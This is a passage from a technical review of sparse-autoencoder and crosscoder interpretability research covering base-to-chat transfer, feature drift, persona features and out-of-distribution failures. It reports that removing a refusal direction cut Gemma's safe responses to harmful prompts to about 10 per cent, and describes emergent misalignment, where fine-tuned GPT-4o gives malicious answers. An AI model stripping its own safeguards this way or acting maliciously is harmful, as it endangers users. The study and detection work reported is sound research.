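An SAE moved from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B was usable but poor, leaving up to 42 per cent of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the transferred latents can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. Transferred SAEs are more useful as a starting point for training. On a pair of Pythia models, starting from one reduced the computation needed to reach about 90 per cent explained variance by 30 to 50 per cent, even after counting the computation used to fit the maps between the models.

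The models in each pair came from the same family and had similar training data, so the method may not work as well for unrelated models. The method could also help explain the failure on Gemma v1. If fine-tuning mostly rotated or shifted the activations, an affine map between the base and chat models should restore much of the SAE's performance.

### Feature drift

Base SAEs could transfer well simply because the base and chat models' activations are nearly the same. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *Feature Drift*, which is that fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly existing features fire, and creates few new ones.

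Galichin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. For each model they used three layers and 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. Testing on chat logs instead of SlimPajama raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent. The text therefore mattered more than the model version for reconstruction as well. Unexplained variance rose very little in either step for the Qwen2.5 models, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

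To test whether similar activations explain the transfer, they ran the base and chat models on the same SlimPajama text. On 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer, the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. They kept only these tokens and calculated two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's squared error on the chat activation with the squared distance between the two activations:

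$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

The SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, with an error 0.3 to 0.7 times as large. The intersection ratio, which is the number of latents that fire in both models divided by the number that fire in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them.

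These results show that an SAE can reconstruct chat activations that differ from the base model's, and that it uses different latents to do so. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates few new features. An explained ratio of 0.5 means that the error is half as large as the whole change between the models, so the error could include new features. The overlap is also low partly because the tokens were chosen for having different activations in the two models. A useful control would be the overlap between pairs of base model activations that are as far apart as the base and chat activations.

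The SAE also has a fixed list of directions. If the chat model uses a new direction, the SAE can only represent it with old latents or leave it in the error. *Feature Drift* therefore could not have found a latent for a new feature, however many there were. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that because its SAEs stay fixed, any change in a latent's score reflects a real change in the model. That is correct, but the change could be a new feature that overlaps with the old latent.

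Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They found the 64 latents that fired much more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones in the chat model, and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. The best combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Choosing latents by their activity in the base model gave only 0.34, and the two sets of 64 shared five latents.

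Removing the combined direction from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless prompts. So the existing latents capture a part of the refusal direction that strongly affects behaviour. But a cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves 74 per cent of the direction's squared length unexplained. The unexplained part may be new in the chat model, or it may be a feature that the base model already had but the SAE lacks because it was trained on web text. Training an SAE on the base model with chat logs could help show which.

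### Can good reconstruction hide a new feature?

A dictionary can lack a feature added by fine-tuning and still score well, as the Pile dictionary did without a refusal latent. Suppose the variance of the activations is 100, and fine-tuning adds a feature of squared strength 20 that occurs on one token in 1,000. Missing it completely adds 0.02 to the average squared error, so explained variance falls by 0.02 percentage points. If missing it also raises the loss by 3 on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by 0.003. On the scale used for Mistral, that lowers loss recovered by about 0.03 points.

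An SAE can also reconstruct a new feature well without having a latent for it. Imagine that the chat model learns a feature in the direction

$$g = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + d_3}{\sqrt{3}}$$

where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are perpendicular directions of existing latents. The base SAE can reconstruct $g$ perfectly by giving each of these latents a score of about 0.58. A researcher would see three old features firing together more often, and could not tell from the reconstruction that the chat model had learned a single new one.

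Many features that chat training adds could be easy to miss in this way because they matter on few tokens. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the predictions of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models differ more than three times as much near the start of a reply as over the whole reply.

### One dictionary for both models

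A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a more direct way to look for features that only one model has. It trains a single dictionary on the activations of both models. Each latent has one score $f_j$, computed from both activations, but two decoder directions:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

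If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

The value of $\Delta_j$ is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base direction is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

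### How shared concepts come to look exclusive

The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty that adds up the lengths of both directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model in two ways.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and $\lambda = 0.6$. As with an ordinary SAE, the penalty reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$, or 0.3. The latent then contributes 0.7 to the chat reconstruction and nothing to the base reconstruction, so it looks chat-only even though the base model also represents the concept.

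The other is latent decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. For example, if a concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared latent has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, in units of $\lambda$. The crosscoder could also learn one latent for only the base model and another for only the chat model, each with a penalty of 1. The total is the same, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, with one base-only and one chat-only latent pointing in exactly the same direction.

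### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these mistakes, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's chat contribution that best fits some target vectors $y_i$:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_i \lVert \beta\,f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \rVert^2$$

They solve this for both models, first with the reconstruction errors as targets and then with the reconstructions, and each time divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. The chat error here includes the latent's own contribution. If the concept is still present in the base model's error, the error ratio is high, which indicates complete shrinkage. In the example with strengths of 1 and 0.3, the error ratio would be 0.3. If other latents have reconstructed the concept in the base model, the reconstruction ratio is high, which indicates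 latent decoupling. They treat a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

The researchers trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with a mixture of web and chat text and an L0 of 100. The first used an L1 penalty and had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. The second used BatchTopK and had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. BatchTopK helps because it does not penalise the length of a direction, so a small contribution to the base model can survive. It also limits how many latents can fire, so using two latents for a shared concept takes up a place that another latent could use.

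Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ and split them in half by $\Delta_j$. Near the start of a reply, adding the higher half closed 50 per cent of the gap between the models, and adding the lower half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half worked slightly better, so $\Delta_j$ did not identify the latents that mattered there.

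Some of the BatchTopK latents fired on requests for harmful instructions, requests based on stereotypes, or false statements by the user. About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. A dictionary trained on text without those markers would probably lack many of these latents.

Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Using all the latents closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of a reply, but only 59 per cent over the full reply. Over the full reply, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did.

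Crosscoders can also miss real differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the standard training objective favours shared features, because one shared latent reduces the error for both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) finds that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the small changes made by narrow fine-tuning. So a crosscoder may wrongly label some shared concepts as exclusive to one model and miss some concepts that really are exclusive. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that an apparent difference between two models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

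### New features or new uses?

The crosscoder and feature drift results are compatible, although crosscoders find features specific to the chat model and the drift experiments find old features in new roles. Suppose the base model uses a certain direction on text about violent crime, and the chat model also uses it at the end of harmful requests. On those requests, only the chat model's activation contains the direction. A crosscoder could therefore learn a chat-only latent for harmful requests, while an SAE trained on the base model would show an old latent firing in a new context.

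Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that fires at different times. Other text on which the base model uses the same direction would show that the direction is old. A search that found no such text would be weaker evidence that the direction is new, because it might have covered the wrong text.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a base SAE to investigate emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, or on bad advice about a narrow subject such as car maintenance, can also make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

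OpenAI trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of documents from the pretraining distribution. The researchers chose pretraining text because they expected the features that matter most for generalisation to form during pretraining. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, and 64 of them fire on each token. The researchers then applied it to conversations with the chat version, so both the model and the text differed from those used in training.

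They ran the chat model on 44 prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 latents whose average scores rose the most. They then tested whether adding each latent's direction to the activations made the original model misaligned, and whether subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The ten latents with the strongest effects included several for sarcasm. The strongest, the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text, and in chat logs on prompts that ask the model to play a character without ethical limits.

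The increase in this latent's score perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main set of fine-tuning experiments. The score also rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in the tests. A base SAE can therefore be very useful on a chat model. This comparison suits a base SAE because the same SAE processes the chat model before and after fine-tuning, so errors caused by the move from base to chat affect both measurements and should partly cancel.

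A latent's score might still rise just because the fine-tuning data concern a particular subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison that cancels out changes due only to the subject, leaving those specific to the harmful training. The finding does not depend on using a base SAE, since researchers have also found similar persona latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SAEs trained directly on the chat models. The training corpus for these SAEs was about 70 per cent pretraining text and 30 per cent chat, with a small amount of misaligned text.

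OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same SAE to look for latents whose scores fell. The latent whose score fell most fires on clear, practical explanations in web documents. In conversations, it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Strengthening it reduced misaligned answers to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. This looks like a clear example of feature drift, because a latent learned from ordinary documents has become associated with the assistant's role.

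The search could only find latents already in the dictionary, so it does not show whether the harmful fine-tuning also created new features. Wang and colleagues point out that theirs was a relatively easy case, because the fine-tuning was brief and they already knew which behaviour to look for. They suggest that longer fine-tuning may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

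## What happens when a dictionary is applied to text unlike its training text?

Researchers often train a dictionary on web text and then apply it to out-of-distribution text, which differs in kind from the training corpus. An example is messages written to get past a model's safeguards. The model and the dictionary stay fixed, but the activations may contain features the dictionary never learned, or familiar features in new combinations.

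In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used typos to test how SAEs respond to text unlike their training text. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, one character at a time, and then trained SAEs on the same stories. The stories have almost no typos, so misspelt words were new to both the model and the SAEs. When every word had a typo, nearly 30 per cent more latents fired over a passage at layer 6. More latents also fired in Llama 3.1 8B when exam questions contained typos, and the model answered fewer questions correctly.

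Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the model infers from garbled input. But the SAE may instead be combining several existing latents to approximate a direction it has no latent for. An increase in active latents is consistent with both explanations.

### A geometric explanation

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose that new text changes the directions a model uses most, while the dictionary stays aligned with the old ones. (They are a different team from the one that studied crowded latents across seeds.)

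They summarise the activations on a body of text by their second-moment matrix:

$$M = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top M u$ is the average squared size of the activations along $u$. The $r$ perpendicular directions with the largest values, which are the leading eigenvectors of $M$, span the active subspace. Let $\Pi_{\text{train}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projections onto the active subspaces of the training text and the new text. A projection keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. Similarly, $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ projects onto the $r$ directions in which the decoder's columns are most concentrated. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the dictionary's subspace and the new text's active subspace:

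$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero if the subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. One limits how large the gap can be if the dictionary's subspace matches the active subspace of its training text:

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{train}}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{train}} \rVert_F$$

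Here $\gamma_{\text{train}}$ is the difference between the $r$th and $(r+1)$th largest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{train}}$. A large gap therefore requires either a large change in the second moments or a training text with no clear boundary between its active directions and the rest.

The other bound relates the gap to the error from keeping only the part of each activation that lies in a subspace, $L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \Pi x\rVert^2$, averaged over the new text:

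$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_n}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_n$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{new}}$, and $\gamma_{\text{new}}$ is defined in the same way as $\gamma_{\text{train}}$. The middle term is the extra error from using the dictionary's subspace instead of the best one, and the outer terms bound it above and below in terms of the square of the gap.

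For example, take two dimensions and $r = 1$. Suppose activations on the new text have an average squared size of 10 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction, and the dictionary's direction is 30 degrees from the first. Then $\Delta^2 = 2\sin^2 30° = 0.5$. The best direction leaves an error of 1, and the dictionary's direction leaves 3.25. The extra error of 2.25 equals both bounds because there are only two eigenvalues.

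### Rotating and refitting the decoder

Lim and colleagues use this account to repair a dictionary without retraining it. They first rotate the decoder into the new text's active subspace:

$$W' = U_{\text{new}}\,T\,U_{\text{dec}}^\top\,W_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $U_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's $r$ leading directions, and the columns of $U_{\text{new}}$ are those of the new text. $T$ is the orthogonal matrix that keeps $W'$ as close as possible to the original decoder. This step discards any part of a latent's direction that lies outside the span of the dictionary's $r$ leading directions.

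They then refit the directions by least squares, so that the old scores reconstruct the new activations as closely as possible. They penalize directions that leave the active subspace or move far from the rotated ones. The encoder stays frozen, so the same latents fire as strongly as before. The repair uses about 2,000 unlabelled activations and takes under three seconds for either of the two main models they tested.

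Those models were GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. For each, they trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream. They also trained a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs a feedforward layer's output from the layer's input. They tested the SAEs and transcoders on web text newer than the models, companies' financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts that tend to make models state falsehoods.

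Their main causal score measures how much the most important latents matter to a prediction. They remove the top 32 latents and see how far the model's raw score $\ell$ for the target token falls, relative to the effect of removing every latent:

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{\text{without 32}}}{\lvert \ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{\text{none}} \rvert}$$

A score of 1 means that removing 32 latents lowers the prediction as much as removing all of them would change it. The score can exceed 1 if the remaining latents work against the prediction. The results for SAEs were:

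| Model and text | Original SAE | Retrained on the new text | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, newer web text | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2, hallucination prompts | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 |
| Pythia, newer web text | 1.536 | 1.681 | 1.677 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 1.690 | 1.848 | 1.946 |
| Pythia, hallucination prompts | 1.425 | 1.855 | 1.885 |

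The repaired SAEs outperformed the original SAEs in every comparison and the retrained SAEs in five of six. They also scored higher than SAE Boost and SAEs trained on self-generated text.

Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Lim and colleagues chose the repair's settings for each kind of text partly by monitoring the same score on held-out examples. The repair also raised the SAE's score from 1.438 to 1.508 on new samples from Pythia's original training corpus, so not all of the gain comes from correcting for unfamiliar text. With a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the repair raised the score on hallucination prompts only from 0.789 to 0.794.

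### Closing the gap can make the explanation worse

If misalignment were the main problem, rotating the dictionary into the right subspace should solve most of it. Lim and colleagues tested each step separately on the GPT-2 transcoder with hallucination prompts:

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
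| Rotation and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely, but the causal score fell by 40 per cent, so a small gap is not enough for a faithful explanation. Refitting alone achieved half of the full improvement even though most of the gap remained. Rotation still seems to give the refit a better starting point, since the two together scored highest.

The bounds allow this result because they concern projections. A projection uses the best point in the subspace for each activation, but a dictionary can only produce the points given by its encoder's scores. Rotation changes the directions but keeps the old scores, which may no longer combine them correctly. In this test, it also reduced every direction to 32 dimensions out of 768, which may have removed useful information.

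A more basic difficulty is that the GPT-2 dictionaries have 24,576 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so they almost certainly span all of it. No direction in the new text is then outside their span. If $r$ were 768, both projections would leave every vector unchanged, the gap would be zero for any text, and the rotation closest to the original decoder would be the identity. The gap therefore measures which directions a dictionary emphasises, and its size depends on $r$. If such a dictionary reconstructs new text badly, the reason must be that no small set of latents can combine to give the right vector, or that the encoder chooses the wrong latents or scores.

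The measurements for SAEs also fit the theory poorly. With $r = 64$, the largest possible gap is 11.3, and two random subspaces of GPT-2's residual stream would have a gap of about 10.8. The GPT-2 SAE already had a gap of 9.76 on text like its training corpus, although the first bound assumes that this gap is close to zero. On filings and hallucination prompts, the gap rose to 10.98 and 10.95. Despite these nearly equal gaps, inserting the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.009 on filings and 0.041 on hallucination prompts. The theory fits the GPT-2 transcoder better, since its gap rose from 5.89 on familiar text to nearly 10 on the same two kinds of new text.

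But rotation is not always harmful. The repaired GPT-2 SAEs in the first table used rotation alone, with $r = 512$. At that rank, rotation can leave much more of the dictionary intact and may help mainly by removing directions the new text rarely uses.

### Does a latent keep its meaning when its direction changes?

The repair changes what each latent contributes to the activation but not when it fires. Researchers usually describe a latent from the passages on which it fires, so a description written before the repair would still look correct afterwards, even if the latent's effect had changed.

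Suvorikova and colleagues derive how a latent's scores and its direction together determine its effect. Suppose the model's output depends linearly on the activation through a matrix $J$. The similarity between the effects of two latents, with directions $d$ and $d'$, is then

$$\rho \cdot \cos(Jd,\, Jd')$$

where $\rho$ measures how similarly they fire. Comparing a latent before and after the repair gives $\rho = 1$, so the similarity depends entirely on how the two directions affect the output. It could be close to 1, zero or even negative. Lim and colleagues likewise warn that keeping the scores unchanged does not guarantee the same meaning or causal effect.

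They give an example in which the effect reverses. On a prompt where the next word was "American", they chose three transcoder latents and measured how much these favoured nationalities over unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original directions and +1.39 with the repaired ones, so together the latents went from favouring the unrelated words to favouring nationalities, although they fired equally strongly in both cases. The model's own computation had not changed, so the two dictionaries describe it in conflicting ways.

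That example favours the repair, because the latents were chosen by their effect after it. A fairer test used the original transcoder and familiar text to choose three latents each for nationalities, first names and professions. On new hallucination prompts, the latents' contributions kept the same sign 93 to 96 per cent of the time. Most of these latents kept roughly the same role, but nine are too few to show that this holds across a dictionary, so it is worth retesting a repaired latent's effect before using it to explain or steer a model.

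### Can one latent recognise a concept in different settings?

A latent chosen using one kind of example can mislead a researcher who applies it to another kind, even if the dictionary is unchanged. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* with answerability, meaning whether the available information is enough to answer a question. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model.

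They selected latents using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. They then tried the best latents on four other sets:

- IDK, which has similar questions about short passages
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions
- equations, some with a variable whose value is missing
- questions about the age of a celebrity or an unknown person

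On SQuAD, the best single latents were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for a linear probe trained on the whole activation. Both methods were unreliable on the other sets, though at layer 31 several latents and the probe did well on equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and some did fairly well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ.

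At layer 20, the latents chosen with SQuAD mostly did worse. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched the dictionary directly, they found good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities that the usual selection procedure had missed. Combining more of the latents chosen with SQuAD improved the results on SQuAD but elsewhere did not beat the best single latent. This makes sense if each setting has its own latents, because a latent that fires only on equations cannot be selected using ordinary passages.

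Heindrich and colleagues suggest that feature splitting is partly responsible. Absorption of a general latent for unanswerable questions could have a similar effect. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a related problem with images, where accurate detection of an unseen concept may cover only part of it. A latent that works well on one set of examples therefore needs testing on other forms of the same concept.

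### Harmful intent and chat data

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind built classifiers for harmful messages from SAE latents, using activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The classifiers did worse than a linear probe. The team had expected them to have an advantage on unfamiliar text, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation.

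The training set had about 4,000 messages. Some included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's safeguards. Others contained a harmful request but asked the model only to do something harmless with it, such as count its words. The out-of-distribution set used different sources and jailbreaks, and its harmless tasks included repeating a request in capital letters. A classifier therefore had to recognise the user's intent, not just dangerous words.

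A linear probe on the whole activation was almost perfect even on the out-of-distribution messages, where it ranked a harmful message above a harmless one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The best single latent could not fit even the training set. Classifiers using about 20 latents fit the training set and did well on new messages of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution messages.

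Unsuitable training text was an obvious possible reason for the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on pretraining text formatted as user messages, without real conversations. The team tried fine-tuning these SAEs on chat data and training new ones from scratch on chat data alone. Each approach closed about half the gap.

The team also tried adding the classifier's own training messages to the fine-tuning data, which should have made the relevant concepts more frequent, and resetting some latents to make room for new ones. Neither change made a significant difference, although the measurements were noisy. This suggests that the rest of the gap does not come simply from a shortage of relevant text.

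The reconstruction lacked some of the relevant information altogether. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's full reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the activation when tested on familiar messages, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar text would therefore have revealed almost none of this loss. With the SAE fine-tuned on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar messages was 0.039, so fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

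Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for the SAE's failure on this test. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal, so that using few latents doesn't prevent reliance on those patterns. They think a mixture of these explanations is likely.

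The concept's vagueness cannot fully explain the gap, because a similar one appears when the true features are known exactly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, compares how well linear probes and SAEs detect such features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.974 and the best SAE reached about 0.88. The comparison favors the probes, because they were trained with labels and the SAEs were not, but it shows that SAEs can miss information that is easy to read from the activations.

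SAEs were more useful for checking the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless messages, because only the harmless set contained questions. The DeepMind team corrected this and other differences in formatting, which probably helped the linear probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could also detect accidental patterns of this kind. After its own results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

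### New combinations of familiar features

Text can also be unfamiliar because it combines known features in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations to find out which part of an SAE fails in this case. Each activation was a sum of a few feature directions from a known list, which had more directions than the activations had dimensions. The first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test. The task was to decide whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5.

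One alternative to an SAE's one-pass encoder is to keep the dictionary and solve for the best scores separately for each activation:

$$\min_{f}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_i f_i\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lvert f_i\rvert$$

This calculation, done with an algorithm called FISTA, depends on which features occurred together in training only through the dictionary. If the encoder were the main problem, replacing it with FISTA should help a great deal.

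With the true dictionary, FISTA was correct about 97 per cent of the time on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the task was solvable. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the SAE's directions were far from the true ones and better scores could not compensate for that. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the dictionary both fail, but that the dictionary is the limiting factor.

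An older method learns dictionaries by alternating between solving for the scores and updating the directions. With 500 features, it was right 92 per cent of the time on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. With many more features, it also learned poor dictionaries and fell behind the probe. Extra training data helped the older method in a smaller test with 100 features, but did not close the gap for SAEs.

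Linear probes are not a reliable alternative either, since some that fitted the training combinations perfectly failed on new ones. They failed because reading a feature with a linear probe requires the directions to be further apart than solving for a sparse combination does. For a million features with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a linear method needs about 20,000 dimensions and a sparse one about 920. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent shows only that some concepts are easy to read linearly.

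These experiments complement those of Lim and colleagues, who changed the directions and froze the encoder. Both point to the dictionary's directions as a source of failure, but for different reasons. In the geometric account, the directions suited the old text but not the new text. In the artificial data, they were already wrong, which became apparent only when features appeared in new combinations. For instance, a dictionary that had merged Latin with legal maxims could reconstruct its training text well and fail only when applied to Latin poetry. Refitting it to poetry might improve its scores there without separating the two features.

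Nobody has yet shown that language-model SAEs fail on new combinations for this reason. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B only on ordinary held-out text. Across eight classification tasks on Gemma, the older method averaged 95.8 per cent, linear probes 95.6 and TopK SAEs 94.6. A direct test would need natural text with every example of a particular combination of concepts removed, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that provides such text.

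## Do the features describe the model or the text?

When a dictionary fails on new text, a natural suspicion is that its latents described the old text more than the model. That suspicion covers three separate claims, which need different evidence:

- **Selection:** the model has many features, and the text determines which of them get latents.
- **Shaping:** the text changes the directions of latents, by merging features that occur together or splitting one feature into several.
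- **Inheritance:** a latent reflects a pattern in the text that almost any network would pass on to its activations, even if it had learned nothing.

Selection, shaping and inheritance can all apply to the same latent. Suppose a corpus of legal writing produces a latent for Latin maxims. The latent exists because maxims are common in that corpus (selection), and its direction may combine Latin with law (shaping). If it fires only on a few distinctive tokens such as "habeas", a network with random weights might produce a similar one (inheritance).

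Selection weakens claims about the model the least, because every latent found would still be one of the model's features. With shaping, a latent still gives some information about the model, but it may divide the model's concepts in the wrong places. Inheritance is the most serious, because the latent would not be evidence of anything the model learned.

### Evidence for selection and shaping

The clearest evidence for selection comes from testing whether an SAE finds a feature that researchers know about independently. The refusal direction, for example, had a close latent in a dictionary trained on chat logs but not in one trained on web text. With artificial data, researchers can run the same test on thousands of features at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about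 20 active at a time. The most common feature was up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Which features an autoencoder finds depends on more than their frequency. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the other designs recovered almost none. So a feature may be missing because of the training method as well as the text.

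The best test of shaping would be to change how often two concepts occur together, keep everything else the same, and see whether the latents' directions change. An easier test is to write a suspicious latent as a combination of latents from a better dictionary. Peng and colleagues did this with a latent from a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents. It fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, the robots of the *Transformers* films and Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*. In the dictionary of 131,072 latents, separate latents respond to the films, to electrical transformers and to geometric transformations. Both dictionaries used the same corpus, so in this case the narrow width caused the mixture. Showing that the text caused a mixture would require dictionaries of the same width trained on different corpora.

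### Networks with random weights

If a pattern comes from the text alone, it should survive when someone destroys the model's learned weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, using the residual streams of five versions of each model:

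- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (the vectors that first represent each token)
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

Heap and colleagues then scored automated descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE by how well each description predicted the tokens on which its latent fired. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Explained variance was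 broadly similar in the trained and randomised networks.

Randomising the weights removes what the model learned but keeps a consistent link between tokens and activations. The noise control keeps the learned weights but breaks that link. The scores held up when the weights were randomised but collapsed in the noise control, so they depend heavily on tokens having consistent vectors. This doesn't show that the learned weights contribute nothing, because even a trained model cannot compute anything sensible from noise.

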